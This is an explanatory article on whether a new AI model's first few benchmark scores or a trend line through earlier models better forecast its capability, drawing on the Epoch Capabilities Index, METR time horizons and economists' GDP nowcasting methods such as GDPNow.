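# When early, partial evaluations of AI models forecast capability better than trend extrapolation

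## What partial evaluations and trend forecasts are

Companies that build large AI models announce each new model with some of its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and more scores come out later. Suppose a company announces a model today with four scores, and about forty more will follow over the coming weeks, some from the company and some from outside testers. A forecaster who has to say today how capable the model is can use the four scores, or she can ignore them and extrapolate from the trend in earlier models.

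These numbers are realistic. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 language benchmarks in the release of Qwen3.5 and 43 in the release of Kimi K2.5. Launch graphs can show far fewer. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its graphs covered nine benchmarks and indices, one of them internal to OpenAI. The blogger thezvi called the graphs "as always somewhat selected" in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

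A partial evaluation is a set of test results for a model that covers only some of the benchmarks, test items, settings or model versions in the full evaluation. Coverage is the share of the full evaluation that has results, so four scores out of forty-four is 9% coverage. Forecasters have to define the full evaluation themselves, because public results are never complete. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found scores for only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs, even after dropping the models and benchmarks with the fewest results.

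A trend forecast extends a pattern in earlier models and uses no results from the new one.

### Two scales of capability

A raw score is a poor measure of a model's capability because it depends on how hard the test is. In data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 mini on its medium setting scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. To compare models across such tests, the institute publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

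The index rests on a curve that links a model's capability to its expected score on each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

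| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A forecaster with one early score uses the benchmark's curve to infer capability from that score, so the curve's slope determines how much an error in the score affects the estimate. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point corresponds to about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and about two on WeirdML. A score that is accidentally five percentage points too high therefore overstates capability by about one ECI point on ARC-AGI and two and a half on WeirdML. ARC-AGI's steeper curve gives more precise estimates, but over a narrower range of models.

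The curve is almost flat near 0% and 100%, so a score there gives little information about capability. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. These scores show that the model is near or beyond the top of each benchmark's range, but not how far beyond. Ihle and Bynke's *A benchmark is a sensor* therefore treats every score as a measurement of capability with an error bar, whose width depends on the model's position on the curve. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, and none of these three would count.

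The curve assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) concede that this is false but keep the assumption for its simplicity. Epoch AI now fits the curve with a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. Neither version uses release dates or training compute. This matters for a comparison with trend forecasts because any steady rise in the ECI over time comes from the scores and was not built into the scale.

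METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

### Four kinds of partial evaluation

An evaluation can be partial because it covers few benchmarks, and this can mislead forecasters. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down Astra's ECI of 166 by subject. Astra performed like a model at 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and like a model at 164 on software engineering alone. A forecaster who had seen only the mathematics results would have placed Astra four points too high. One who had seen only the software results would have wrongly ranked it below Anthropic's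 Claude Fable 5.1, which stood at 167 on software but 164 overall.

The results may instead cover only a few items from one benchmark, in which case ordinary sampling theory applies. If a model can solve 60% of a large pool of problems, its score on 50 problems drawn at random will typically be off by about seven percentage points, and on 500 problems by about two. Testers can do better than random draws by picking informative items. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's review of this work, one such method, MetaBench, keeps 3% of the items from six benchmarks and preserves the overall conclusions.

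Testers may also have had only an early version of the model. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the finished o1 three months later, and Epoch AI scores them at 135.8 and 142.7. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.2 in its April 2026 version and 155.2 in its August version. Gains of six or seven points are large, but a later version does not always score higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June, although the error bars overlap so much that the dip may be noise.

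The last kind is limited elicitation. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Epoch AI says it uses plain settings for its own tests: the provider's default temperature (which controls how random the answers are), no standing instructions to the model, and on several benchmarks a request to reason step by step without worked examples. Plain settings make models easier to compare but may leave some ability unused. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, citing earlier work, report that changing the harness, the software that runs the test, can move a score by more than five percentage points, while repeated runs with identical prompts differ by one to three points.

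Real launches combine these. The four scores in the opening example might come from a preview version that the developer tested with its own carefully tuned software, on benchmarks it chose.

### Trend forecasts over time and over compute

To make the simpler trend forecast, the forecaster plots the capability of earlier models against their release dates, fits a line and reads off its value at the new model's date. Epoch AI did this with the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. Its line rises by 14 points a year and gives 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. The interval is for the next model that sets a record, not for any model released that week.

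A trend line over release dates also predicts the same score for every model released on the same day. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July 2026, and their ECIs were 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2.

A forecaster can also fit capability against training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making the model, instead of against the date. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores generally follow a roughly S-shaped path both over time and as compute grows, so either quantity can serve as the horizontal axis. Developers often keep the compute figure secret, however, so the forecaster has to estimate it. The relation between compute and capability also drifts as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that each year a developer needs about six times less compute to reach the same capability. On that estimate, a line fitted only to models from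 two years ago would overstate the compute needed today for a given capability by a factor of about 36. A compute trend therefore also needs a correction for the date.

### Fixing the target

The target is the quantity the forecaster is trying to predict. She has to choose it before comparing methods, because a method that predicts one target well can be useless for another.

A forecaster predicting the ECI of a company's next flagship model has only the trend to go on until the model is released. Once the first scores appear, she can forecast from either the trend or those partial results. She still has to specify which model counts as the flagship, since a release can include several versions. GPT-5.6, for example, has three.

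The best score on one benchmark by December is a maximum over all models, including unreleased ones. An existing score sets a floor if it counts under the question's rules. OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so if that score counts, only two percentage points remain uncertain and a trend adds almost nothing. If the record were 30%, the floor would rule out much less and the trend would provide most of the information.

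Both methods can underestimate what a particular model can do with full elicitation. Early scores from plain settings may be too low, and so may a trend through earlier models tested in equally plain settings. More scores of the same sort would not fix this, and a single result from testers who worked hard to bring out the model's ability could be more informative than all of them.

Two models from the late summer of 2026 show how much this choice matters. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data up to 1 September, predicted an ECI of 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 166, so the trend missed by less than a point and did better than forecasts from either the mathematics results or the software results alone. When DeepSeek released its August version of V4 Pro, the same line stood at 164.5, but the model scored 155.2, more than nine points lower.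 Using the April version's score as the forecast, itself only a partial guide, would have missed by six points. The line forecast the record ECI, and DeepSeek's model was far below the record. A trend fitted to DeepSeek's own earlier models would have been a fairer comparison.

The target must also specify the date on which its value will be read. Epoch AI fits all models jointly, so new scores for other models can change a model's value. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164 soon after Astra's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it was 166 by 23 October 2026. Whatever caused the change, two points is more than the trend's error on Astra. A usable target is therefore something like "the ECI of this model version, as published on 1 December", with the test settings stated if the measure does not already fix them.

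### Comparing the two by their errors

With the target fixed, the forecaster can estimate how far each method tends to miss it. Suppose she has recorded each method's forecast minus the final ECI for four earlier models. The numbers here are invented.

| Method | Four misses (ECI points) | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four scores | +1, +3, +1, +3 | +2 | 1 | 5 |
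| Trend | −4, +2, +4, −2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| First four scores, more flattering choice | +3, +5, +3, +5 | +4 | 1 | 17 |

Bias is the average of the signed misses. Variance is the average squared distance of the misses from that average, so it measures scatter. The mean squared error is the average of the squared misses, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. For the first four scores, the mean squared error is 1 + 2² = 5.

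In this example, the trend is right on average and the early scores are always too high. The early scores are still the better guide because their errors are small, while the trend's errors vary widely. In the last row, the developers have picked more flattering benchmarks, which raises every early forecast by two points. The forecasts are no more scattered, but their mean squared error rises to 17, and the trend is clearly better. Close agreement among early results is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since all of them may be wrong in the same direction.

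The four kinds of partial evaluation differ in how much bias and variance they add. Testing on a small random sample of items adds variance, which shrinks as testers run more items. Testing early versions or using plain settings mostly adds a downward bias, which running more items doesn't reduce. Using a small set of benchmarks adds variance, and probably an upward bias too if the developer chose the set. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the evaluations they report, and it offsets this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards that publish results whether or not they are favorable. Trend forecasts also have both kinds of error. Individual models scatter around the trend line, which adds variance, and the whole line is biased if the pace of progress has changed or if the new model belongs to a weaker group than the models used to fit the line.

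The forecaster should use whichever has the smaller mean squared error, the partial result or the trend, although a weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either. On launch day she cannot observe the bias or variance of the four scores she has, so she has to estimate both from earlier releases whose first results and final figures are on record.

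## How economists weigh early data against a trend

Economists have decades of records comparing forecasts based on early data with forecasts based on past trends. Every quarter, they estimate the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces, before the official figure is published. They can extend the pattern of past quarters or use the monthly statistics already released. Later they can check both estimates against the official figure.

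In the United States and Britain, the first official estimate of a quarter's GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends, as Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues note in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (2013). On 20 January, the newest GDP figure therefore describes July to September. Until the next one appears, central banks and investors rely on a nowcast, an estimate of current GDP made from incomplete data.

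### The jagged edge

Monthly statistics are published sooner than GDP, but on different dates from one another. The middle column below gives publication delays that Bańbura and colleagues list for US data from January 2011. The right-hand column shows what data a forecaster would have on 22 March if every month followed the same schedule.

| Indicator | Publication date, relative to the end of the period it covers | Latest period available on 22 March |
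|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed business survey | 10 days before | March |
| Employment | 7 days after | February |
| Industrial production | 14 days after | February |
| Consumer spending | 29 days after | January |
| Exports and imports | 43 days after | January |
| GDP | 28 days after | October to December |

In a spreadsheet with a column for each indicator and a row for each month, the columns would end at different rows, which economists call the jagged edge. The forecaster could cut every monthly column back to January, the last month they all cover, but she would lose the March survey, her only figure on the current month.

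The traditional solution is a bridge equation, a regression of quarterly GDP growth on one or a few monthly indicators. The forecaster fills in an indicator's missing months by extrapolating from its past values, then puts the resulting quarterly figure into the regression. A bridge equation can handle only a few indicators, but central banks follow hundreds.

### One model for 200 indicators

*Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) presents a single model for about 200 US economic series. In 2003, the US Federal Reserve began a project to use the model, and the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund later built their own versions.

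The model assumes that most economic indicators rise and fall together. Each indicator is a mix of a few common factors, which nobody observes directly, and movements of its own:

indicator = average + (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + own noise

The loadings measure how strongly the indicator responds to each factor. Giannone and colleagues use two factors, so GDP growth in their model depends on two numbers instead of 200. An ordinary regression on all 200 series would not have worked, because their data cover only 92 quarters, from 1982 to 2004.

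They first cut the data off at the last month that every series covers. They then get a rough estimate of the factors from these data using principal components, a technique that finds the combinations of series that account for most of their joint movement. From those rough factors, they estimate the loadings, the amount of noise in each series, and an equation that predicts each month's factors from the previous month's.

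They then re-estimate the factors on the full data set, including the jagged edge, using a Kalman smoother. For the latest month, the smoother starts from the prediction based on earlier months and adjusts it towards the new figures, giving less weight to noisier series. A final regression converts the factors into an estimate of GDP growth.

Giannone and colleagues treat a missing observation as one with infinite noise variance, so the smoother gives it zero weight and needs no filled-in value. If no series has a March value yet, the March factors are the model's prediction from February, and the GDP estimate is a trend forecast. In this model the trend is a gradual return to average growth, because the swings in the factors die out. Once the first March figure is out, its noise variance drops from infinity to the series' normal value, and the estimate moves away from the trend. The forecaster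 therefore never has to choose a day to switch from the trend to the data.

### Accuracy over the course of a quarter

Giannone and colleagues show that new data cannot increase the uncertainty of a nowcast if the figures already published are not revised. New data only add information, and the model can give a useless figure no weight. However, this result applies only to the uncertainty the model calculates. If the model has the relationships between the series wrong, a new figure can still make the actual errors larger.

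To measure actual errors, they went back over 1995 to 2004 and made a nowcast after each of 15 groups of monthly releases, using only the months of data a forecaster would have had by then. They used the figures as they stood in March 2005, so the test ignores the effect of revisions. The benchmark was a naive forecast of constant growth.

In the first month of the quarter, the model did worse than the naive forecast. The industrial production release, which at that stage covers the month before the quarter began, made the model's forecast even less accurate. The model first beat the naive forecast when the employment report came out at the start of the second month. Its mean squared error was then 0.91 times the naive forecast's, so its typical error was about 5% smaller. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, had a ratio of 0.94 at about the same stage.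 The model's errors kept falling as more releases came in.

The same model did worse than the naive forecast for later quarters. Its squared error was 1.05 times as large for the next quarter and 1.25 times as large for three quarters ahead, and the professional forecasters did even worse. The model's sophistication gave it no advantage without data on the quarter being forecast. Bańbura and colleagues, reviewing studies from many countries, also find that GDP forecasts beat an assumption of constant growth by a substantial margin only at very short horizons, mainly for the current quarter.

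Some releases moved the nowcast much more than others, and much of the difference came from when they were published. The group containing the Philadelphia Fed's business survey improved the nowcast most, because the survey was the first release to describe the current month. Industrial production measures output directly, but it added almost nothing because earlier releases had already provided most of the same information. If two releases contain identical information, only the first changes the nowcast. An earlier version of the work, Giannone, Reichlin and Small's *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (2005), separated the effect of a release's timing from that of its content and found that direct measures of activity matter a good deal once timing is removed.

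Bańbura and colleagues used just 24 series, tested them on the figures available at the time, and again found that accuracy improved through the quarter. But adding daily stock prices, interest rates and exchange rates did not make the nowcast more precise. They also cite earlier work in which detailed breakdowns of each release barely improved the nowcast but did not make it worse.

### Surprises and their weights

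A nowcasting model produces a forecast of every indicator as well as of GDP. Bańbura and colleagues use this to explain each change in the GDP estimate:

change in nowcast = sum over new figures of weight × (published figure − model's forecast of it)

They call the difference in brackets the news. Suppose the model forecasts that industrial production will rise by 0.4%, and the weight on that series is 0.5. If the published rise is 0.1%, the news is −0.3 percentage points and the nowcast falls by 0.15 points. If it is 0.4%, the nowcast does not change, even though output grew.

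The weights are the coefficients from a regression of GDP growth on the news. A series gets a large weight if its surprises usually go with surprises in GDP, and a small one if it is noisy. When several figures come out together and their surprises overlap, the regression divides the effect between them, so the model does not count the same information twice.

A bridge equation works similarly for a single indicator. Grover, Kliesen and McCracken (2016), in *A Macroeconomic News Index for Constructing Nowcasts*, give the example of housing starts, the number of homes on which builders have begun work. Early in March, a first-quarter forecast uses the actual January figure and assumed figures for February and March. When the February figure comes out in mid-March, the forecast changes according to how far the assumption was off. They add that agencies repeatedly revise the monthly figures,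 which the formula doesn't account for. A nowcast can therefore change when an agency corrects the January figure, even if no new month of data has come out.

### GDPNow

The best-documented public nowcast is GDPNow, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has published since 2014. It forecasts 13 components of GDP, such as residential investment and government spending, and adds them up the way the official statisticians do (Higgins, 2014).

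For most components of GDP, GDPNow makes two forecasts. One comes from bridge equations that use the monthly data. The other uses only past quarters of GDP and its components, so it is a trend forecast in the sense used here. GDPNow then takes a weighted average of the two. *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (Higgins, 2025) gives the weights for the third quarter of 2025 on 31 July, when almost no data on the quarter existed, and on 3 October, just after the quarter ended.

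| Component | Weight on monthly data, 31 July | Weight on monthly data, 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Goods exports and imports | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Business structures | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Inventories | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Residential investment | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Equipment | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Federal government spending | 0.07 | 0.38 |

The choice of weights can change the forecast a lot. On 3 October the monthly data implied that investment in business structures was shrinking at an annual rate of 6.3%, while the trend implied a decline of 1.7%. GDPNow gave the monthly data a weight of 0.88 and forecast a fall of 5.8%. With July's weights, it would have forecast a fall of 2.7% from the same two numbers.

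The weights also depend on how closely the early data match the target. Monthly construction spending has a correlation of 0.97 with the main part of business structures, so it should get a high weight once most of the data are in. The monthly data on federal spending match their target much less closely, and even in October the trend had most of the weight.

GDPNow gets its weights from a regression of past growth on the two forecasts. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025), the regression uses data back to 1985. For most components it leaves out the four quarters of 2020, when the pandemic caused extreme swings, and since 2023 it has given recent quarters more weight than older ones. These choices balance the number of past cases against their relevance.

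The same surprise can also push two reasonable models' estimates in opposite directions. In early September 2025, a trade report showed a jump in US imports. The New York Fed's model, which relies on common factors, raised its GDP estimate slightly because imports usually grow when the economy does. GDPNow subtracts imports when calculating GDP, as the national accounts do, and cut its estimate of trade's contribution to growth from 0.69 to 0.24 percentage points. Stronger consumption and equipment investment offset the cut, so its overall growth estimate stayed at 3.0%.

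### GDPNow's errors

The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page reports an average absolute error of 0.77 percentage points for the final nowcasts from the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025. For comparison, US growth, measured at an annual rate, is often between 2 and 4 percent. The root-mean-squared error is much higher, at 1.17 points, because squaring the errors gives most of the weight to a few very large misses.

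Professional forecasters are a tougher comparison than constant growth. For 2011 to 2016, the Atlanta Fed compared GDPNow with the average forecast in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, both about two weeks before the official release. GDPNow missed by 0.56 percentage points on average and the survey by 0.60. Only six of the 49 economists were individually more accurate than GDPNow. That is impressive for a model that uses no human judgment, but 19 quarters are too few to rank two methods whose average errors differ by only 0.04 points. The Atlanta Fed sees no compelling evidence that GDPNow is more accurate than the professionals.

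From mid-2014 to the end of 2019, GDPNow's average error was 0.51 points, against 0.52 for the Blue Chip survey, another poll of professional forecasters. During the pandemic, from the start of 2020 to mid-2021, GDPNow's average error rose to 2.20 points and the survey's to 1.58, according to the Atlanta Fed (2021). The professionals could read about rising infections and government payments to households and adjust their forecasts before the effects appeared in any monthly statistic, whereas GDPNow's forecast could reflect those effects only after the statistics were published.

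New data sometimes made GDPNow's forecasts worse in this period, despite the theoretical result that more data cannot hurt. Higgins and McTier found in *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic* that its forecasts of government spending no longer improved as the quarter went on. In the version then in use, they even became less accurate after the release of a monthly manufacturing survey, because the large swings of 2020 had distorted the relationships the model used to turn the survey into a spending forecast.

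Errors have since fallen. An older edition of the Atlanta Fed page gave an average error of 0.82 points up to the third quarter of 2022. Combined with the newer figure, that implies an average of roughly 0.6 for the next eleven quarters. Individual misses can still be large. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reported that official growth for the first quarter of 2026 was 2.0%, 0.8 points above the final nowcast.

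GDPNow's largest miss since 2020 came in the first quarter of 2025, when companies rushed to bring gold into the United States. GDPNow counted the gold as imports, which lowered its estimate, but the official accounts leave out gold held as an investment. The Atlanta Fed introduced a version without gold in March. That version was more accurate, though Higgins calls its miss "still noteworthy".

A similar problem affected inventories. For years, the official inventory figures for one group of wholesalers had matched the Census Bureau's monthly data almost exactly, and GDPNow used this to predict revisions. In March 2025, after a surge in drug imports, the official statisticians adjusted the monthly data by hand, and the two no longer matched. A long record of close agreement is good evidence for an early indicator only while people keep producing both numbers the same way.

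### Revisions to the official figure

Statistical agencies have to choose between publishing early and publishing accurately, and most do both by releasing a series of estimates. Since 2016 Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has published a first flash estimate of GDP about 30 days after the quarter ends and a fuller one about two weeks later. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis published these figures for growth in the second quarter of 2025:

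| Date of estimate | Days after the quarter ended | Growth, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 28 August 2025 | 59 | 3.3% |
| 25 September 2025 | 87 | 3.8% |

Eight weeks later, the estimate had changed by 0.8 points, about as much as GDPNow's average error. A forecaster who predicted 3.8% in July would have looked wrong for two months. The Atlanta Fed measures GDPNow's errors against the first estimate, while Bańbura and colleagues measure theirs against the final data. Both choices are reasonable, but the error figures are not comparable.

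The first official estimate is itself partly a nowcast. Some source data do not exist yet after 30 days, so the Bureau fills the gaps with its own assumptions, which it publishes in a table.

Whether a forecaster should correct an early figure depends on why it later changes. In *News or Noise*, a 1986 paper on US output, Mankiw and Shapiro distinguished two cases. In the noise case, the early figure equals the final one plus a random measurement error. High early figures tend to be high partly because of that error, so the statistical agency will on average revise them down. In the news case, the early figure is the best possible forecast from the data available, and it changes only because new information arrives, so nobody could have predicted the direction of the revision.

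Economists can tell from past revisions which case applies. If the revisions are noise, the errors make early figures vary more than final ones, and regressing the revision on the early figure gives a negative slope. If the revisions are news, early figures vary less than final ones and the slope is zero. Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to US gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, were mostly news. Two years earlier, they and David Runkle had found the opposite for early figures on the US money supply.

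A forecaster should take a news-type early figure at face value and shrink a noise-type one towards its usual level. If past early figures one point above the usual level ended up, on average, only 0.8 points above it, she should make the same reduction now. Either way, the estimate remains uncertain. Even if the change from 3.0% to 3.8% was pure news, the July figure was still 0.8 points off.

### Reporting delays in epidemics

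Epidemiologists face a simpler version of the problem. They want to know how many people fell ill on each recent day, but doctors and laboratories take days to report cases. Raw counts therefore almost always appear to fall over the most recent days, even when the epidemic is growing.

If reporting delays are stable, data from past outbreaks or earlier weeks show what share of cases is normally reported within, for example, one, three or five days. Dividing the current count by that share gives an estimate of the final count.

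| Day of illness | Cases reported so far | Usual share reported by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days ago | 180 | 90% | 200 |
| 3 days ago | 154 | 70% | 220 |
| Yesterday | 72 | 30% | 240 |

The raw counts fall by more than half, while the corrected counts rise by a fifth. The correction is least reliable for the newest day, because dividing by a small share magnifies any error in that share. If yesterday's true share were 25%, the estimate would be 288 instead of 240. The same five-point error for the oldest day would raise the estimate only from 200 to 212.

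Delays can also change during an outbreak, for example when laboratories are overloaded. Höhle and an der Heiden (2014) developed a statistical version of the correction for hospital cases in Germany's 2011 *E. coli* outbreak. It estimates the delays and the course of the epidemic together and gives a range for each day's count. For the newest days, where few reports are in, such a method has to rely more on the recent course of the epidemic, as GDPNow in July relies on past quarters.

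### How far the analogy goes

A table of AI models and their benchmark scores has a jagged edge too, because newer models are missing more scores. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so a few common factors, or even one, can summarize many of them, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The news formula also applies to AI benchmarks. A trend forecast of a model's capability implies an expected score on each benchmark, through the curve that links the two. If the trend implies 80% on a benchmark and the company announces 82%, the forecaster has learned little, however impressive 82% looks. She should write down the expected scores before the launch, so that she cannot adjust them to fit the results. She should also expect a fifth mathematics benchmark to add less information than the first.

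Economists' treatment of missing data applies less well to AI evaluations. Giving a missing figure zero weight is right only if the reason it is missing is unrelated to its value. This is nearly always true of economic statistics, because agencies set the release dates in advance. Even when a government shutdown stopped most US data in autumn 2025, the gap gave no information about growth. The Atlanta Fed kept updating GDPNow with private data, and investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow growth estimate for Q3 rises to 4.0% from 3.9%* (2025) reported that a manufacturing survey raised the estimate by 0.1 percentage points. The first official estimate for that quarter came out on 23 December, about two months late.

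AI companies have no fixed calendar for releasing benchmark scores, and they may leave out a benchmark because their model did badly. A nowcast that gives missing scores zero weight would then be too optimistic. Epidemiologists can scale up partial case counts because late reports are much like early ones. Scaling up early benchmark results could mislead, because later results may come from harder tests or stricter testers.

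Adding more early scores may not cancel out their errors. Giannone and colleagues expect their factors to change little when data are revised, as long as the revision errors are only weakly correlated across series, because the errors then largely cancel over 200 indicators. Launch scores do not meet this condition if one company picked them or produced them with the same tuned software.

AI evaluation also has no equivalent of the official GDP figure. The agency that estimates GDP revises its figures, but it publishes each one on a known date under known rules, so the Atlanta Fed can score GDPNow against the same release every quarter. An AI forecaster has to choose her own target, and if she chooses it after seeing the results, she can make either method look better.

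The naive forecast for GDP is constant growth, which is a weak forecast when growth swings from quarter to quarter, yet early data needed more than a month to beat it. An AI trend line can forecast one target well and another poorly, as GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's August model showed. There is therefore no reason to expect early AI results to beat the trend at the same coverage as economic data.

The most serious difference is the number of past cases. GDPNow's weights are based on about 160 quarters, enough to estimate different weights for different components and stages of the quarter. Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting models is based on 13 models. With so few cases, a forecaster cannot reliably estimate separate weights for launch day, the first week and the first month. She has to use a rougher rule with fewer weights, and one unusual release could change those considerably.

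## Making the trend forecast and measuring its error

A forecaster who extends a trend line also needs to know the typical error of the forecast in order to weigh it against early results. For capability over time, she can calculate that error from the ECI scores that Epoch AI publishes.

### A line through the record-setting models

The ECI line that rises by 14 points a year runs through 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A second line runs through the best non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025 and rises by only 6 points a year.

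To measure how far the 13 models scatter around their line, the forecaster subtracts the line's value on each release date from the model's ECI, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives 14.7. She divides by 11 instead of 13 because the line's height and slope were fitted to these same models, which makes the differences a little too small. Taking the square root gives a scatter of 1.16 points. GPT-5 Pro is farthest from the line, 2.2 points below it, and o1 is 1.6 points above it.

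A forecast for a new model has a larger error than this, because the line itself is uncertain:

squared error = scatter² + scatter²/n + (slope error × years from the average date)²

Here n is the number of models, and the average date is their mean release date, early September 2025. The first term is the new model's scatter around the line, the second is uncertainty about the line's height, and the third is uncertainty about its slope. The slope error is the scatter divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances between each release date and the average date. For these 13 models, it is 0.63 points a year.

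| Forecast for | Years from average date | Scatter term | Height term | Slope term | Typical error (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 0.76 | 1.34 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 3 December 2026 | 1.24 | 1.34 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 3 December 2027 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 1.8 |

For a model released within a few months, most of the forecast error comes from the scatter of individual models around the trend line, so a more precise slope would barely help. The term for uncertainty in the slope grows with the square of the distance in time and becomes larger than the scatter term in July 2027.

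With 13 models, a 90% interval extends about 1.8 typical errors either way, or from 166.3 to 171.4 for 3 December 2026. Epoch AI's published interval for that day, 165.2 to 175.0, is almost twice as wide. The formula treats every ECI score as exact, whereas Epoch AI includes the scores' measurement error by resampling the benchmark data 500 times, refitting the line each time and combining the results. Claude Fable 5, the last model in the series, has a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than expected from the scatter of the whole series. The wider interval is safer to use because recent models' scores probably share much of their error, which can tilt or shift the whole line without making the points look more scattered.

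Neither interval allows for a change of pace after the last data point. Both assume that the line stays straight.

### The frontier and a particular model

The small scatter applies only to models that set a record, and a forecaster rarely knows beforehand whether a model will set one. Epoch AI lists 20 models released after Claude Fable 5, between 9 June 2026 and mid-August. All 20 fell below the trend line, by 2 to 18 points and 8.7 on average. Some were small, cheap versions, and others came from companies behind the leaders.

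The forecaster could subtract 8.7 points from the frontier line for an unspecified model, which would remove the average bias for this group. But the 20 models would still differ from their average by almost four points, over three times the scatter of the record-setters. After the correction, the line's squared error would be more than ten times larger for an unspecified model than for a record-setter.

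She can make a better forecast if she knows which product line the model belongs to. A line through the seven Claude Opus models from Opus 4 to Opus 5 rises by 16 points a year with a scatter of 1.0, so it fits about as closely as the frontier line. But seven models is a small sample, and the line would mislead her if Anthropic started using the Opus name for a different size of model.

Even for flagship models, measuring error only on record-setters makes the trend forecast look more accurate than it is. A flagship that falls short of the record never enters the series, so the forecast's error on it isn't counted.

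### How far back to start the line

A longer series gives a more precise slope but may include years when progress was slower. An ECI line fitted to only the last six of the 13 record-setters, from November 2025 on, rises by 17 points a year and reaches 171.4 on 3 December 2026, compared with 168.8 for the line fitted to all 13. The shorter series has a slope error of 1.6 points a year, more than twice that of the full series, so its steeper slope could be due to chance.

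The choice matters more for the time horizon, which has grown exponentially, because a small difference in the growth rate compounds into a large difference in the forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times from overlapping data. If the doubling time is d days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. The last column of the table applies this formula to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes.

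| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in half a year | Implied horizon, late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 times | 10 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times | 14 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 times | 22 hours |

After a full year, the three forecasts would be about 19, 37 and 93 hours. No error formula for a single fitted line would show this spread, because each line fits its own period well.

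The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, so every horizon in the table is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

The tasks in the test also affect the measured growth rate. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It has also measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimates the times for the rest.

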